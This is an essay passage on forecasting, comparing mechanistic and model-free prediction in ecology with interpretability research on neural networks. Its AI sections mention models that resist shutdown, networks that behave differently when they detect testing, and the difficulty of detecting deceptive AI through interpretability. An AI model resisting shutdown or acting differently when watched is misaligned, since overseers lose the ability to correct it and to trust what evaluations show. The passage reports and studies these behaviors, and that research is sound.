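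| 1.0 | 0.005% | Three-step cycle | High, low, low, repeating |

The last row is the easiest to understand. When there are many adults, they lay many eggs, eat nearly all the pupae, and then nearly all die. Their eggs become larvae after two weeks and pupae after four. By then few adults remain to eat the pupae, so after six weeks there are many adults again. The counts from undisturbed bottles were nearly steady and showed no sign of a six-week cycle, so a curve fitted to them could not have predicted it.

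The experiment was a less severe test than the table suggests. By adding and removing young adults, the team forced the third equation to hold, so the experiment tested only the equations for larvae and pupae. The team chose the settings in advance, using estimates from its earlier work, but compared the counts with patterns calculated from parameters it had refitted to all 24 cultures. It therefore forecast the sequence from steady numbers to cycles to chaos, but partly fitted the exact shapes to the data. At every other count, the team also replaced the adults with others from stock cultures to prevent the beetles from evolving. This kept the mechanism constant, which nobody can do for a wild population. In 2001 Dennis and others refitted the model to 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and cautioned that a claim of chaos is only as reliable as the parameters used to make it.

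### Forecasting from past counts alone

A model can correctly predict that a beetle population will be chaotic but may still fail to forecast how many beetles a bottle will contain next month. In the logistic map, a simple population model that can be chaotic, a population *N*, measured as a fraction of the maximum, becomes *rN*(1 − *N*) at the next step. With *r* = 3.7, populations that start at 0.40 and 0.41 are still close after three steps, at 0.86 and 0.84, but after ten steps they are at 0.53 and 0.83. An ecologist whose counts are off by 20 percent cannot distinguish the two starting points, so even the correct equation soon becomes useless for forecasting the exact number.

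In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data* (2013), Perretti, Munch and Sugihara simulated populations with four chaotic models, so they knew which mechanism had produced each series. They fitted the correct model to noisy counts by a standard Bayesian method and compared its forecasts with those of "model-free" methods, which used only the past counts. They repeated the comparison with real series from flour beetles. The model-free methods forecast better on both the simulated and the real data.

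The best of the model-free methods was state-space reconstruction. To forecast the next count, it finds earlier times in the record when the last few counts were similar to the present ones, and averages the counts that followed. Suppose a population has just fallen from 80 to 20. If it did so three times before, and the next counts were 45, 50 and 52, the forecast is about 49. The method is phenomenological because it contains nothing about births, deaths or cannibalism.

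The result is surprising because the losing model had the right equations. Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, traced the failure to how Perretti and colleagues estimated the parameters. Hartig and Dormann rebuilt the logistic-map case with *r* = 3.7, a little random variation in the population and 20 percent error in the counts. Each series had 100 steps, 50 for fitting and 50 for testing.

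Their explanation starts with σ, the standard deviation of the population over time. Someone who always predicts the average population will typically be wrong by σ. The true chaotic model produces a series that varies just as much, but after enough steps its ups and downs no longer match the real ones. The difference between two unrelated series that each have standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so the true model's long-range errors are about 41 percent larger than those from always predicting the average. A fitting method that tries to match all 50 steps in a row therefore favors a lower, incorrect value of *r*, at which the population settles down, and treats the remaining variation as counting error.

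Hartig and Dormann split each 50-step series into ten five-step pieces and treated the starting population of each piece as unknown. Five steps are too few for the model to diverge far from the data. The estimates of *r* became nearly unbiased, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters. Their short-range errors were also smaller than those Perretti and colleagues had published for the model-free methods.

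This shows that the original contest tested a fitting procedure as much as a kind of model, but not that mechanistic models forecast better in general. Hartig and Dormann tried only the simplest of the four models and conjectured that the others would behave the same way. They did not run the model-free methods themselves. Their forecasts also started from the true population size, which an ecologist in the field would not know.

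Perretti and colleagues replied that the bigger problem is what they call "the true model myth". In a simulation, the correct equations are known, but in the field every model differs from the real system. If the correct model is hard to fit, an incorrect one may do worse. A later paper, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, accepts both problems but still defends models with explicit equations because ecologists can often diagnose why they fail, whereas the reliability of a model-free forecast is unknown. That is a reason to prefer equations when a wrong forecast would have serious consequences, although it doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

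### A rematch on the beetle data

In *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*, Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues returned to real beetles, using 21 series of 41 counts each from seven experimental conditions. They added 20 percent noise to the counts to make them resemble field survey data, fitted each method to the first 32 counts and forecast the last nine. For the mechanistic model, they used the three-equation beetle model, set *c* and *d* to the values the experimenters had imposed, and estimated the other parameters.

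For larvae, the full model beat state-space reconstruction up to 12 weeks ahead. For pupae, reconstruction was better at two weeks and the full model from about six to twelve. Results for adults were mixed. Lagergren and colleagues also built hybrids, which keep the equations for some life stages and use reconstruction for the others. To forecast adults, for example, a hybrid might use the adult equation with future pupae numbers predicted by reconstruction. For every life stage, at least one hybrid beat both pure methods over the first four to six weeks and was about as good as the full model after that.

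The six hybrids had an advantage, however, because the best of six methods will often beat a single rival partly by luck. Lagergren and colleagues identified the best hybrid for each life stage from its errors on the test data. It would have been fairer to choose the hybrid before looking at those nine counts. Hybrids are still a sensible idea, because errors in one equation don't spread through the others and the modeler has fewer parameters to estimate.

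Conditions stayed the same between fitting and testing in all of these contests. A bottle with 96 percent adult mortality in its first 32 counts still had 96 percent in its last nine. Paniw and colleagues would call these forecasts predictions, whereas the original beetle experiments came closer to what they call projections. State-space reconstruction can forecast only what resembles something in its record. If an experimenter suddenly raised adult mortality from 1 to 96 percent, the record would contain no similar episode, but a modeler could change *d* and run the equations again. The beetle experiments and Perretti's contest were about different questions, so their results are compatible.

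### Predicting fish

Fishery managers set catch limits each season, so they have to forecast even when they don't understand the mechanism. One of the model-free method's best-known successes was with sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that Sugihara's team had used it to predict the size of the 2014 run more precisely than any other method did. Including sea surface temperature improved the forecasts, even though it has no simple correlation with the number of salmon. This result covers only one run in one river, and managers also need to know how well the method works for a typical species in a typical year.

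Pennekamp, Adamson and colleagues (2017), in *The practice of prediction*, reviewed forecasting in fisheries and related fields. In one analysis of 206 time series of fish and marine invertebrates, about 70 percent had some predictable structure, but the average correlation between forecasts and later values was only 0.39, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variation. Its researchers thought forecasts one year ahead were feasible but forecasts two to ten years ahead were not yet reliable.

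The equations that fishery scientists commonly use also did poorly. A stock-recruitment curve predicts recruitment, the number of young fish joining the stock, from the quantity of spawning adults. One standard version, the Beverton–Holt curve, rises and levels off like the disc equation. Pennekamp and colleagues report that such curves explained 8.8 percent of the variation in recruitment across a worldwide collection of stocks. The curves describe a real process, since spawning adults produce the young fish, but temperature and other species may affect recruitment much more from year to year.

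So fishery scientists looked for environmental variables that would predict recruitment directly, and they published many correlations with variables such as temperature, wind and salinity. In 1998 the fisheries scientist Ransom Myers reviewed correlations that had been retested with new data and found that only a small proportion held up. Chance explains much of this, because a researcher who tests 20 unrelated variables at the usual 5 percent significance level has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation. But Myers found that correlations for populations at the edge of a species' range often held up. This makes biological sense because temperature may limit recruitment every year at the cold edge of a range, whereas elsewhere the limiting factor may change from year to year.

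### How catch rates hid the loss of the northern cod

A correlation can also fail after managers have come to rely on it. The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's great fisheries. In the 1980s, scientists estimated the size of the stock partly from trawlers' catch rates, the weight of fish caught per hour of fishing. Scientists usually assume that the catch rate equals *qN*, where *N* is the number of fish and *q* is a constant called catchability. If that holds, when the stock halves, the catch rate does too, and the assessors will notice.

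Catchability rose as the stock declined, because the remaining cod gathered in dense groups and skippers with modern equipment became better at finding them. Suppose the number of fish falls by 60 percent while the area they occupy shrinks by half. The density of cod within that smaller area is then 80 percent of what it was. Trawlers go where the cod are, so the catch rate falls by only 20 percent, and improvements in the fleet may hide even that.

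Research vessels, which sample the whole area instead of seeking out fish, gave a less favorable picture. The assessments still overestimated the stock for years, and managers allowed catches it could not sustain. In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery, which put tens of thousands of people out of work.

The assessments that failed were partly mechanistic, because they tracked how many fish of each age survived from one year to the next. But that calculation depended on data about the stock's current size, and a fitted constant, *q*, linked those data to the number of fish. More trawler data of the same kind would not have helped, because the behavior of the cod and the fleet affected every observation. A mechanistic account of how trawlers find fish would at least have shown that *q* could rise.

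### Shorebirds that lose their mudflats

Population models with measured birth and death rates can forecast poorly, as catch rates can. *Ability of matrix models to explain the past and predict the future* (2013) describes a test on 82 populations of 20 plant species on three continents. The researchers used data from individually marked plants to estimate how plants moved between life stages, then compared the models' forecasts with population sizes at least five years later. Only 40 percent of the actual sizes fell within the 95 percent forecast intervals. These models used imposed rates, the practice that Radchuk and colleagues criticize.

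Ecologists have used the alternative, simulating each animal, to study shorebirds for decades. Richard Stillman, John Goss-Custard and others built such a model of oystercatchers that feed on mussels in winter on England's Exe estuary. They calibrated it with data from 1976 to 1980 and tested it on later winters, up to 1991, when there were more birds. The model correctly predicted that a larger share of birds would starve as numbers rose beyond the densities used to calibrate it.

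A harder test came when a barrage flooded the mudflats of Cardiff Bay in Wales, where redshanks had fed in winter. Goss-Custard, Stillman and colleagues adjusted one parameter until a similar model reproduced the death rate from before the flooding, then removed the mudflats from the model. It predicted that winter mortality would rise by 3.65 percent, and the observed rise was 3.17 percent. This was one species at one site, and estimates of bird mortality are imprecise, so the closeness of the two numbers may be partly luck. The better evidence is that the model used how birds feed to predict a rise of roughly the right size.

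A similar approach worked less well for muskoxen in the Arctic. *Mechanisms matter* (Boult and Evans, 2021) discusses a model that simulates how each animal obtains and uses energy. The model explained a link between severe winters and low numbers of calves. Deep snow makes food harder to reach, so pregnant females are more likely to abort and young calves struggle to compete for food. The model captured just under half of the variation in population change, which Boult and Evans consider quite successful. But it predicted poorly through several mild winters, when something other than access to food was probably driving the changes.

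### Forecast horizon, data and cost

A model's forecast horizon is how far ahead its forecasts are good enough for a particular user. The same model may have a horizon of a year for a fishery manager and ten years for someone who only needs to know whether the stock will survive. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* explains that statistical methods can have a longer horizon than mechanistic models when a population's numbers depend strongly on its recent numbers. For some wild animal populations, using the latest count as the forecast was the most accurate method.

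Pennekamp and colleagues found that neither approach was clearly better across the fields they reviewed. In a retrospective analysis of Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, for instance, a statistical regression identified the farms at risk slightly better than a dynamic model did. The regression could succeed without a mechanism because it was tested on the same farms and outbreak that had supplied the data. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about which model would do better if the government changed its vaccination policy or a different strain arrived.

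Boult and Evans see both the need for data and ecologists' working habits as obstacles to mechanistic models. Climate scientists have one planet to model, and large teams build several models of it and improve them repeatedly. In ecology, a small team often builds the only model of a population and rarely develops or tests it further.

The amount of work a mechanistic model requires is clearest in inSTREAM, a trout model that helps officials decide how much water to leave in a river. Railsback, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) report in *Empirical ecology to support mechanistic modelling* that its representation of the trout's life cycle draws on about 150 published studies, and that its development and use have taken 25 years. They call such models "knowledge-hungry" because, besides long records of population size, a modeler needs to know things like how fast a trout digests food in warm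 water and how depth protects it from birds. After an analysis showed that the effect of depth was critical to inSTREAM's predictions, ecologists measured that effect in a field experiment.

Even with that much knowledge, inSTREAM once failed badly. It predicted that trout in one stream would die out because they couldn't find enough food in muddy water, but the population persisted. The failure led researchers to discover that trout rely on a different way of feeding in muddy water. This fits the argument that a failed mechanistic forecast helps researchers work out where to look, but the discovery would have come too late for a manager who had acted on the forecast.

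The Cardiff Bay study suggested that a mechanistic model of shorebirds can be ready in a few weeks if it needs no new fieldwork, because many of the parameters are already in the literature. That estimate leaves out the decades ecologists had already spent watching shorebirds feed. The effort needed to build the next model therefore depends heavily on whether the earlier work applies to it.

Railsback and colleagues, who build such models themselves, argue that ecologists could make them easier to build by designing experiments differently. A laboratory that measures the energy use of five trout at each of 5, 10 and 15°C can establish that they use significantly more at 15°C, but a modeler still has to guess what happens at 20°C. Testing one fish at each of 11 temperatures from 1 to 25°C gives noisier data but requires fewer fish. In an example that Railsback and colleagues generated from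 inSTREAM's equations, this second design showed that energy use rises gradually up to about 18°C and then much more steeply. They recommend including stressful conditions, which experimenters often avoid because the results vary more and the animals may suffer.

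## Whether ecology's lesson applies to neural networks

Ecologists' mechanistic models did well in new conditions when they were based on something that stayed the same, such as photosynthesis or a bird's need for food. Ecology's lesson applies to AI only if the process that a mechanistic model represents also works the same way in the new conditions.

It also helps if the process can be measured separately from the behavior to be predicted. This second condition is not strictly necessary, since the fitted tree models in the fossil pollen study transferred as well as the measured ones. But independent measurement can expose a wrong mechanism that happens to fit the data. Connolly and colleagues give the example of neutral models of biodiversity, which treat all species as equivalent and attribute differences in their abundance to chance. When ecologists fitted early versions to data, the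 models implied implausible rates of species formation.

### What stays the same in a network

A neural network seems to meet the first condition better than an ecosystem does. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it applies the same arithmetic to unfamiliar prompts as to familiar ones. Researchers can read every weight and activation and repeat a run exactly. They can also stop a run halfway, change one activation and observe the effect, whereas ecologists cannot rerun a past winter with half the mudflats removed.

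Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) how a model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal activity that represents Dallas triggers activity for Texas, which combines with activity for "capital" to produce Austin. If this account is right, replacing the Texas activity with activity for California should make the model answer Sacramento. Researchers can measure the parts of such an account on some prompts and use it to predict the answers to others, so it can also meet the second condition.

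A network's whole computation stays the same on new inputs because its weights are fixed, but any human explanation leaves most of that computation out. Anyone with the weights can predict the network's output perfectly by running it, but that is just a behavioral evaluation. To predict the output without running the network, people need an explanation, and the fixed weights don't guarantee that the explanation will still match the computation on new inputs.

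So far *g* covers little. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, in a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the researchers had found about 3 percent. They had traced only a small number of the millions of circuits they expected to exist. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a few active features. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) notes that such methods reproduce the activations with significant error, which shows no sign of going away.

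Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, is more hopeful about complete explanations but concedes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests. Techniques have improved on weaker tests. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, to explain one simple behavior, and they left another main type of component unexplained. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. But it did this in models it had trained from scratch to be easy to interpret, so the result may not hold for ordinary models.

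Ablation can also mislead. Suppose components A and B push a model toward the right answer with strengths of 3 and 2. When a researcher removes A, B's push rises to 4. The total falls only from 5 to 4, so A seems to have contributed 1 when it contributed 3. Interpretability researchers call B's compensation self-repair, and Google DeepMind lists it among the reasons that complete reverse-engineering still seems a long way off. A similar problem arises in ecology, where removing one predator may leave more prey for another.

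A component may also perform a different function on new inputs, and a network that detected that it was being tested may behave differently outside the tests.

When developers train a model further or replace it, even *f* changes. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott finds that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a mechanism found in one model will hold in another. Trott separates several things that "the same mechanism" could mean, including the same function, the same position in the network and the same time of appearance in training. Trott then looked for attention heads that focus on the word or word fragment just before the current one, in four sizes of a small language model, using nine copies of each size that differed in their random starting weights.

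These heads appeared at nearly the same time in all of them, after about 1,000 training steps, or under 1 percent of the training data. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how strongly the most focused head attended to the preceding item. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between models of different sizes. So a researcher could expect the next model to have such a head but would have to search for its position again. This was an easy case because almost any language model benefits from using the previous word. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

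### The objection from complexity

Some critics think circuits are the wrong thing to study, even though researchers can see the weights. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly and nonlinearly connected parts that together behave in ways a smaller number of them would not. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, don't trace molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

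Forecasters predict the weather mechanistically. Their computers solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move between the cells of a grid. The model's parts are blocks of air, much larger than molecules. Connolly and colleagues likewise count a model as mechanistic if its parts are whole species or patches of habitat. The comparison with weather therefore supports choosing a coarser level, but it doesn't weaken the case for mechanistic models.

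Hendrycks and Hiscott propose working at a coarser level through representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. But researchers usually find these patterns by comparing a network's activations on contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest statements. A pattern found this way is much like a probe and may transfer to new conditions no better than one.

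Their second argument is that an advanced model is too large to be captured in a short explanation. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If so short a text captured what the model does, engineers could have built a far smaller model. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever summarize a whole model in a paragraph, but a forecaster seldom needs to explain the whole model. The disc equation, which has two parameters, predicts how many prey a predator eats but not which ones, and the number is enough for many purposes.

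The same argument is harder to answer for exceptions. A short explanation keeps the main pattern and leaves out the unusual cases, which Hendrycks and Hiscott point out are often the dangerous ones. An account of why a model usually refuses to help with a crime may not explain the rare prompt that gets past the refusal. A fitted curve has the same weakness, so the objection doesn't favor behavioral extrapolation. But a mechanistic account deserves no extra trust about rare failures unless it covers whatever causes them.

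Some of their evidence comes from explanations in the field that failed to transfer to new data. In 2021 researchers found that the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT shared a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. In both cases researchers chose an explanation because it fit one set of data, which ecologists would call inverse parameterization. These failures are strong evidence against that practice, but weaker evidence against explanations derived from a model's weights and tested on new inputs.

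Google DeepMind's team ran a more direct test. It expected probes built on sparse-autoencoder features to work better off-distribution than ordinary probes, because people can interpret those features. The probes mostly did not. This result deserves weight because researchers have rarely predicted a transfer advantage and then tested for it, but a probe is still a fitted classifier even when its inputs are interpretable. Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Google DeepMind's team disagrees and still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about.

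### The objection from irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, takes its objection from ecology itself. It quotes at length from Beckage and colleagues, who argue that many ecosystems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can give their future state without working through all the steps in between. The Earth's orbit, by contrast, is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a million years without calculating each orbit along the way.

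A chaotic system is not necessarily irreducible. The logistic map is chaotic at *r* = 4, yet if the starting population is sin²θ, the population after any number of steps *n* is sin²(2ⁿθ). From a start of 0.10, this formula gives 0.29 after three steps without calculating the first two. Nobody has a comparable formula for *r* = 3.7, the value in the earlier forecasting example, and the only known way to calculate step ten exactly is to calculate the nine steps before it.

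The essay argues that a powerful AI interacting with its surroundings will plausibly be irreducible too. If so, the most efficient way to predict what it does in an environment would be to run it in that exact environment, and knowing its circuits would offer no shortcut. As a warning, the essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion European effort to simulate a brain from the neurons up, which it says failed because the brain is irreducible. But the critic it quotes, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, called the simulation "radically premature", which is a complaint about missing knowledge, whereas AI researchers already have an exact working copy of the system they want to understand.

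Developers can also run a copy of the network as often as they like for little money, so irreducibility is a smaller obstacle for a network than for an ecosystem. But they can't reproduce the environment the network will face, because next year's conversations haven't happened yet. If no simplified model can predict what will happen in those conversations, then a curve fitted to test scores can't either, since it is also a simplified model. The argument therefore counts against both mechanistic and phenomenological models, and in favor of more realistic tests.

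The essay makes one exception, for coarse models that rest on sound principles. These may predict reliably, as the gas laws predict pressure without following each molecule, but their predictions will be limited and mostly about direction. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Erik agrees that nobody will predict a powerful AI's exact actions but argues that nobody needs to. Someone who knows roughly how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, works can predict that it will win at chess without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, researchers might find a part of a network that checks whether the network is still in training, change the result of that check, and find that the network behaves quite differently.

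Ecology's own results support this reply. The flour beetle model forecast which settings would produce cycles, and the shorebird model forecast a rise in the death rate without identifying which birds would die. Both coarse predictions came from detailed knowledge of what individual animals do. But Beckage and colleagues warn that people can often explain an ecosystem's behavior in hindsight and still be unable to predict it. The same applies to AI, so a circuit diagram drawn after a failure is weak evidence that someone could have foreseen it.

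### Predictions from models that are probably wrong

Since *g* is always incomplete, any specific account of a network is likely to be false in some respect. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defends using such accounts anyway in *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* (2022). He compares the claim that future AI systems will work by explicit search, generating possible actions and choosing the one that scores best, with the claim that they will do something weirder. The second claim is more likely to be true because it covers nearly every possibility, but that also means it predicts almost nothing, whereas researchers can learn something from the first even if it is wrong.

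Hubinger suggests building several different models and trusting a prediction more when all of them lead to it. This is reasonable if the models have different flaws. A commenter on the post points out that it works better for some questions than for others. Training strongly constrains what an AI does on its training tasks, so many models of its internals will agree about its behavior there. Where the outcome is less constrained, equally plausible models can make completely different predictions. Connolly and colleagues describe both problems in ecology, where models with very different assumptions can reproduce the same pattern, and models that share a central assumption can diverge because their minor assumptions differ. They recommend testing several models, each against several predictions. They also warn that researchers who like a model tend not to look for the tests it would fail.

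How much to expect from accounts of a model's internals depends partly on the alternative. Amodei argues for them on the grounds that a model's answers are poor evidence of its intentions if it is hiding them, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists. Amodei wants something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power, and in April 2025 bet strongly that researchers would have it within five to ten years.

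The next month, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and had once agreed with this reasoning, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that it is right about the flaws of behavioral tests but overlooks equally serious ones in interpretability. To show that a model contains no deceptive circuit, researchers would have to know that their search had missed nothing, and no current method comes close to that. Nanda does not expect either approach to provide highly reliable monitoring of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, but he recommends combining them because they are likely to miss different things. A reader with experience in neuroscience added that easy access to a network's insides does not remove the basic problems that have held back the study of brains. In an interview with Robert Wiblin later that year, Nanda went further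 and said the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead.

Gao defends the ambitious version with an argument that ecologists would find familiar. Developers have some idea which changes would break a safety method only if they know why it works, not just that it has worked so far. Nanda's team doesn't dispute this but wants researchers to prove their understanding by using it, for example to make and test a falsifiable prediction. That standard suits the comparison with ecology better than either side's optimism or pessimism, because the growth model met it abroad and the imposed death rates did not.

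Amodei still thinks the matter is urgent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

### Goals and rules as mechanisms

Another kind of account, between a curve fitted to test scores and a diagram of circuits, describes what someone wants and believes. People use such accounts all the time to predict what others will do. An AI might likewise be described as trying to finish its task, believing that nobody is watching, or having learned to agree with the user.

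Connolly and colleagues were not writing about AI, but under their definitions an account of an AI in terms of its goals could be process-based. A process-based model need not refer to anything smaller or more fundamental than the system it describes. Some models of island life, for example, calculate how the number of species changes from the rates at which species arrive, form and die out, without representing which species are present or how any animal lives. An account in terms of goals could similarly describe how an AI's observations change its beliefs, and how its beliefs and goals together determine what it does. It would be mechanistic in their stricter sense only if it also identified parts of the network that hold the beliefs and goals. Most ecologists use the word more loosely and would call the account mechanistic even without this.

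The structure alone isn't enough, since "it did that because it wanted to" fits any behavior. Suppose an assistant helps people choose hotels. In every test, Hotel A was first on the list and cheapest, and the assistant recommended it 98 percent of the time. Someone who extrapolates from the scores will expect it to keep recommending Hotel A. Three other accounts fit the tests equally well: the assistant wants to save the user money, it picks the smallest number in the price column, or it picks whatever is at the top. They predict different recommendations for new lists.

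| New condition | Extrapolation from scores | Wants to save money | Picks the smallest listed price | Picks the first hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is cheapest but last on the list | A | A | A | Another hotel |
| A is first but most expensive | A | Another hotel | Another hotel | A |
| A is first with the lowest listed price, but a note mentions a large extra fee | A | Another hotel | A | A |

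Only the third condition separates the goal from the simpler rule about prices. In that condition, the list looks the same as it did in the tests, and the only change is in what the assistant has reason to believe about the total cost. An explanation based on goals is more than a relabeled curve only if it predicts how behavior will change when beliefs change, including in cases where the fitted curve predicts no change. An explanation based on a learned rule must likewise predict where the rule will give the wrong answer.

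The goal also needs evidence other than the behavior it is meant to predict, such as what training rewarded, how the assistant behaves on unrelated tasks, or its internal activity. If researchers find activity that seems to represent the total cost, then artificially raising that activity for one hotel should make the assistant recommend another. Google DeepMind gives a similar example from work on refusals. If a single pattern of activity makes a model refuse harmful requests, then removing the pattern should make the model comply.

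An account of this kind also has to include ability. A beginner and a grandmaster both want to win at chess, so knowing what they want isn't enough to predict which of them will win. Similarly, predicting that an AI will save users money assumes that it can add up the fees.

Questions about models' goals already matter in practice. A companion post from Google DeepMind's team proposes a "science of misalignment" to investigate why a model took a harmful action. The team studied models that resisted being shut down and looked for a minimal change to the prompt that would stop the behavior. Such a change can separate two explanations. If a model resists in order to keep running, adding a sentence that says shutdown takes priority over its task should make little difference. If it resists because it interprets its instructions as requiring it to finish the task, the same sentence should stop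 the resistance.

An account in terms of goals names no components, so researchers can try it on a later model without first finding the corresponding circuits. But it is also easy to defend when its predictions fail. Connolly and colleagues use the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between a theory's core assumptions and the auxiliary ones that connect it to data. When neutral models of biodiversity gave unrealistic results, ecologists kept the core idea that species are equivalent and changed the assumptions about how new species form. Someone who says that an AI model wants to survive can similarly keep that claim and change the assumptions about what the model believes. If it accepts a shutdown calmly, they can say it believed it was in a test, and if it resists the next one, they can say it believed the threat was real. To rule this out, researchers have to specify what the model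 believes in each condition before they see what it does.

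## Small networks trained to fit the same data by different rules

In the hotel example, three rules gave the same recommendation in every test. Researchers can create that situation on purpose by training many small networks on data that fit two rules equally well. Every network can then score nearly perfectly on ordinary tests, so researchers can't use the scores to predict what a network will do where the rules disagree. If they find an internal difference between the networks, they can use it to predict how each will respond to new inputs where the rules disagree, then run the networks to check.

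Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 270 small networks that fit the same data by different rules in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. The networks' internals helped predict which rule each one followed, though partly through features that did not cause the behavior.

### Counting or nesting

Each network reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and answers true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right. The string `(())()` passes both rules. The string `())(()` passes only the counting rule, because its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened.

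In the training data and the ordinary test, every string either passed both rules or failed both. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 new strings that passed only the counting rule. A network that counts should label them all true, and one that checks nesting should label them all false. The table includes a third rule, which looks only at the first symbol and turned out to matter.

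| String | Counting | Nesting | First symbol opens | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | True | Familiar |
| `())())` | False | False | True | Familiar |
| `))(())` | False | False | False | Familiar |
| `())(()` | True | False | True | New |
| `))((()` | True | False | False | New |

The networks were small transformers, the design behind most language models, with one, two or three layers. They also differed in number of attention heads, random starting weights, order of training examples and strength of weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero during training. All reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings.

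On the new strings, the networks fell into three clusters. Networks in one cluster counted, and 66 networks did so without exception. Those in another tended toward the nesting answer, though only 28 networks gave it at least 90 percent of the time, and many three-layer networks fell in between. In the most extreme case, changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples moved a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

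The third cluster consisted of 18 one-layer networks that answered new strings according to the first symbol. That rule would get only about 75 percent of the familiar strings right, so the networks must have used a better method on those. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol habit comes from a circuit that was useful early in training and that the networks later learned to override on familiar strings. They did not isolate the circuit, but the training records fit their explanation. Weight decay tends to remove unneeded parts of a network, and all 18 networks came from the 30 one-layer networks trained without it. The 60 one-layer networks trained with it all ended up counting. A tester who tried only familiar strings would not have discovered the first-symbol habit, however many they tried.

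### Attention heads that predicted the rule

To predict each network's rule, Li and colleagues looked at where its attention heads focused when it gave its answer at the end of a familiar string. They called a position a violation if the closing parentheses up to that point outnumbered the opening ones. A head counted as hierarchical if it separated violations from other positions on at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both.

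Nearly all of these heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head always focuses on the violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string has more closing than opening parentheses, and otherwise focuses on the other positions. In `())())`, both types focus on the third, fifth and sixth symbols. In `())(((`, a violation-detecting head focuses on the third symbol and a sign-matching head on the other five. Both strings fail both rules, so they could appear in the training data.

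Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head gave the nesting answer on more than half of the new strings. About a third of the networks that did so had no such head. No one-layer network had such a head or learned the nesting rule. The 96 percent is less impressive than it looks, because two-layer networks tended toward nesting anyway.

A stricter test compared the heads with two other predictors on networks left out of the fitting. One predictor used five general statistics about attention, such as how much went to the end of the string. The other used only the training settings: number of layers, number of heads and weight decay.

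| Predictor | AUC, random networks held back | AUC, one training setting held back |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-back networks were a random selection, a network's training settings predicted its rule better than its internals did. In the other test, Li and colleagues held back all 30 networks with a particular depth and weight decay, and the training settings did little better than guessing. The design of the test made this almost inevitable, despite the resemblance to MaxEnt's failure abroad. The 30 networks differed in only one of the three settings, the number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule. The useful result is that the heads could partly distinguish networks trained in the same way, which the settings cannot do.

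The attention statistics did at least as well as the hierarchical heads, even though they don't account for violations. Interpreting the heads was therefore no more accurate than fitting a classifier to the networks' internals, but it gave a prediction that a person can understand. None of the predictors used the networks' outputs, so a finer behavioral measure, such as the networks' confidence on different familiar strings, might also have worked.

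In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared an internal measure with ordinary test scores. They used 48 image classifiers trained on three styles of picture, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, and tested on a fourth. For each class, such as dogs, they extracted the circuit that a network used in each training style. A network scored well on the internal measure if it used similar circuits for dogs in every style and different circuits for dogs and guitars.

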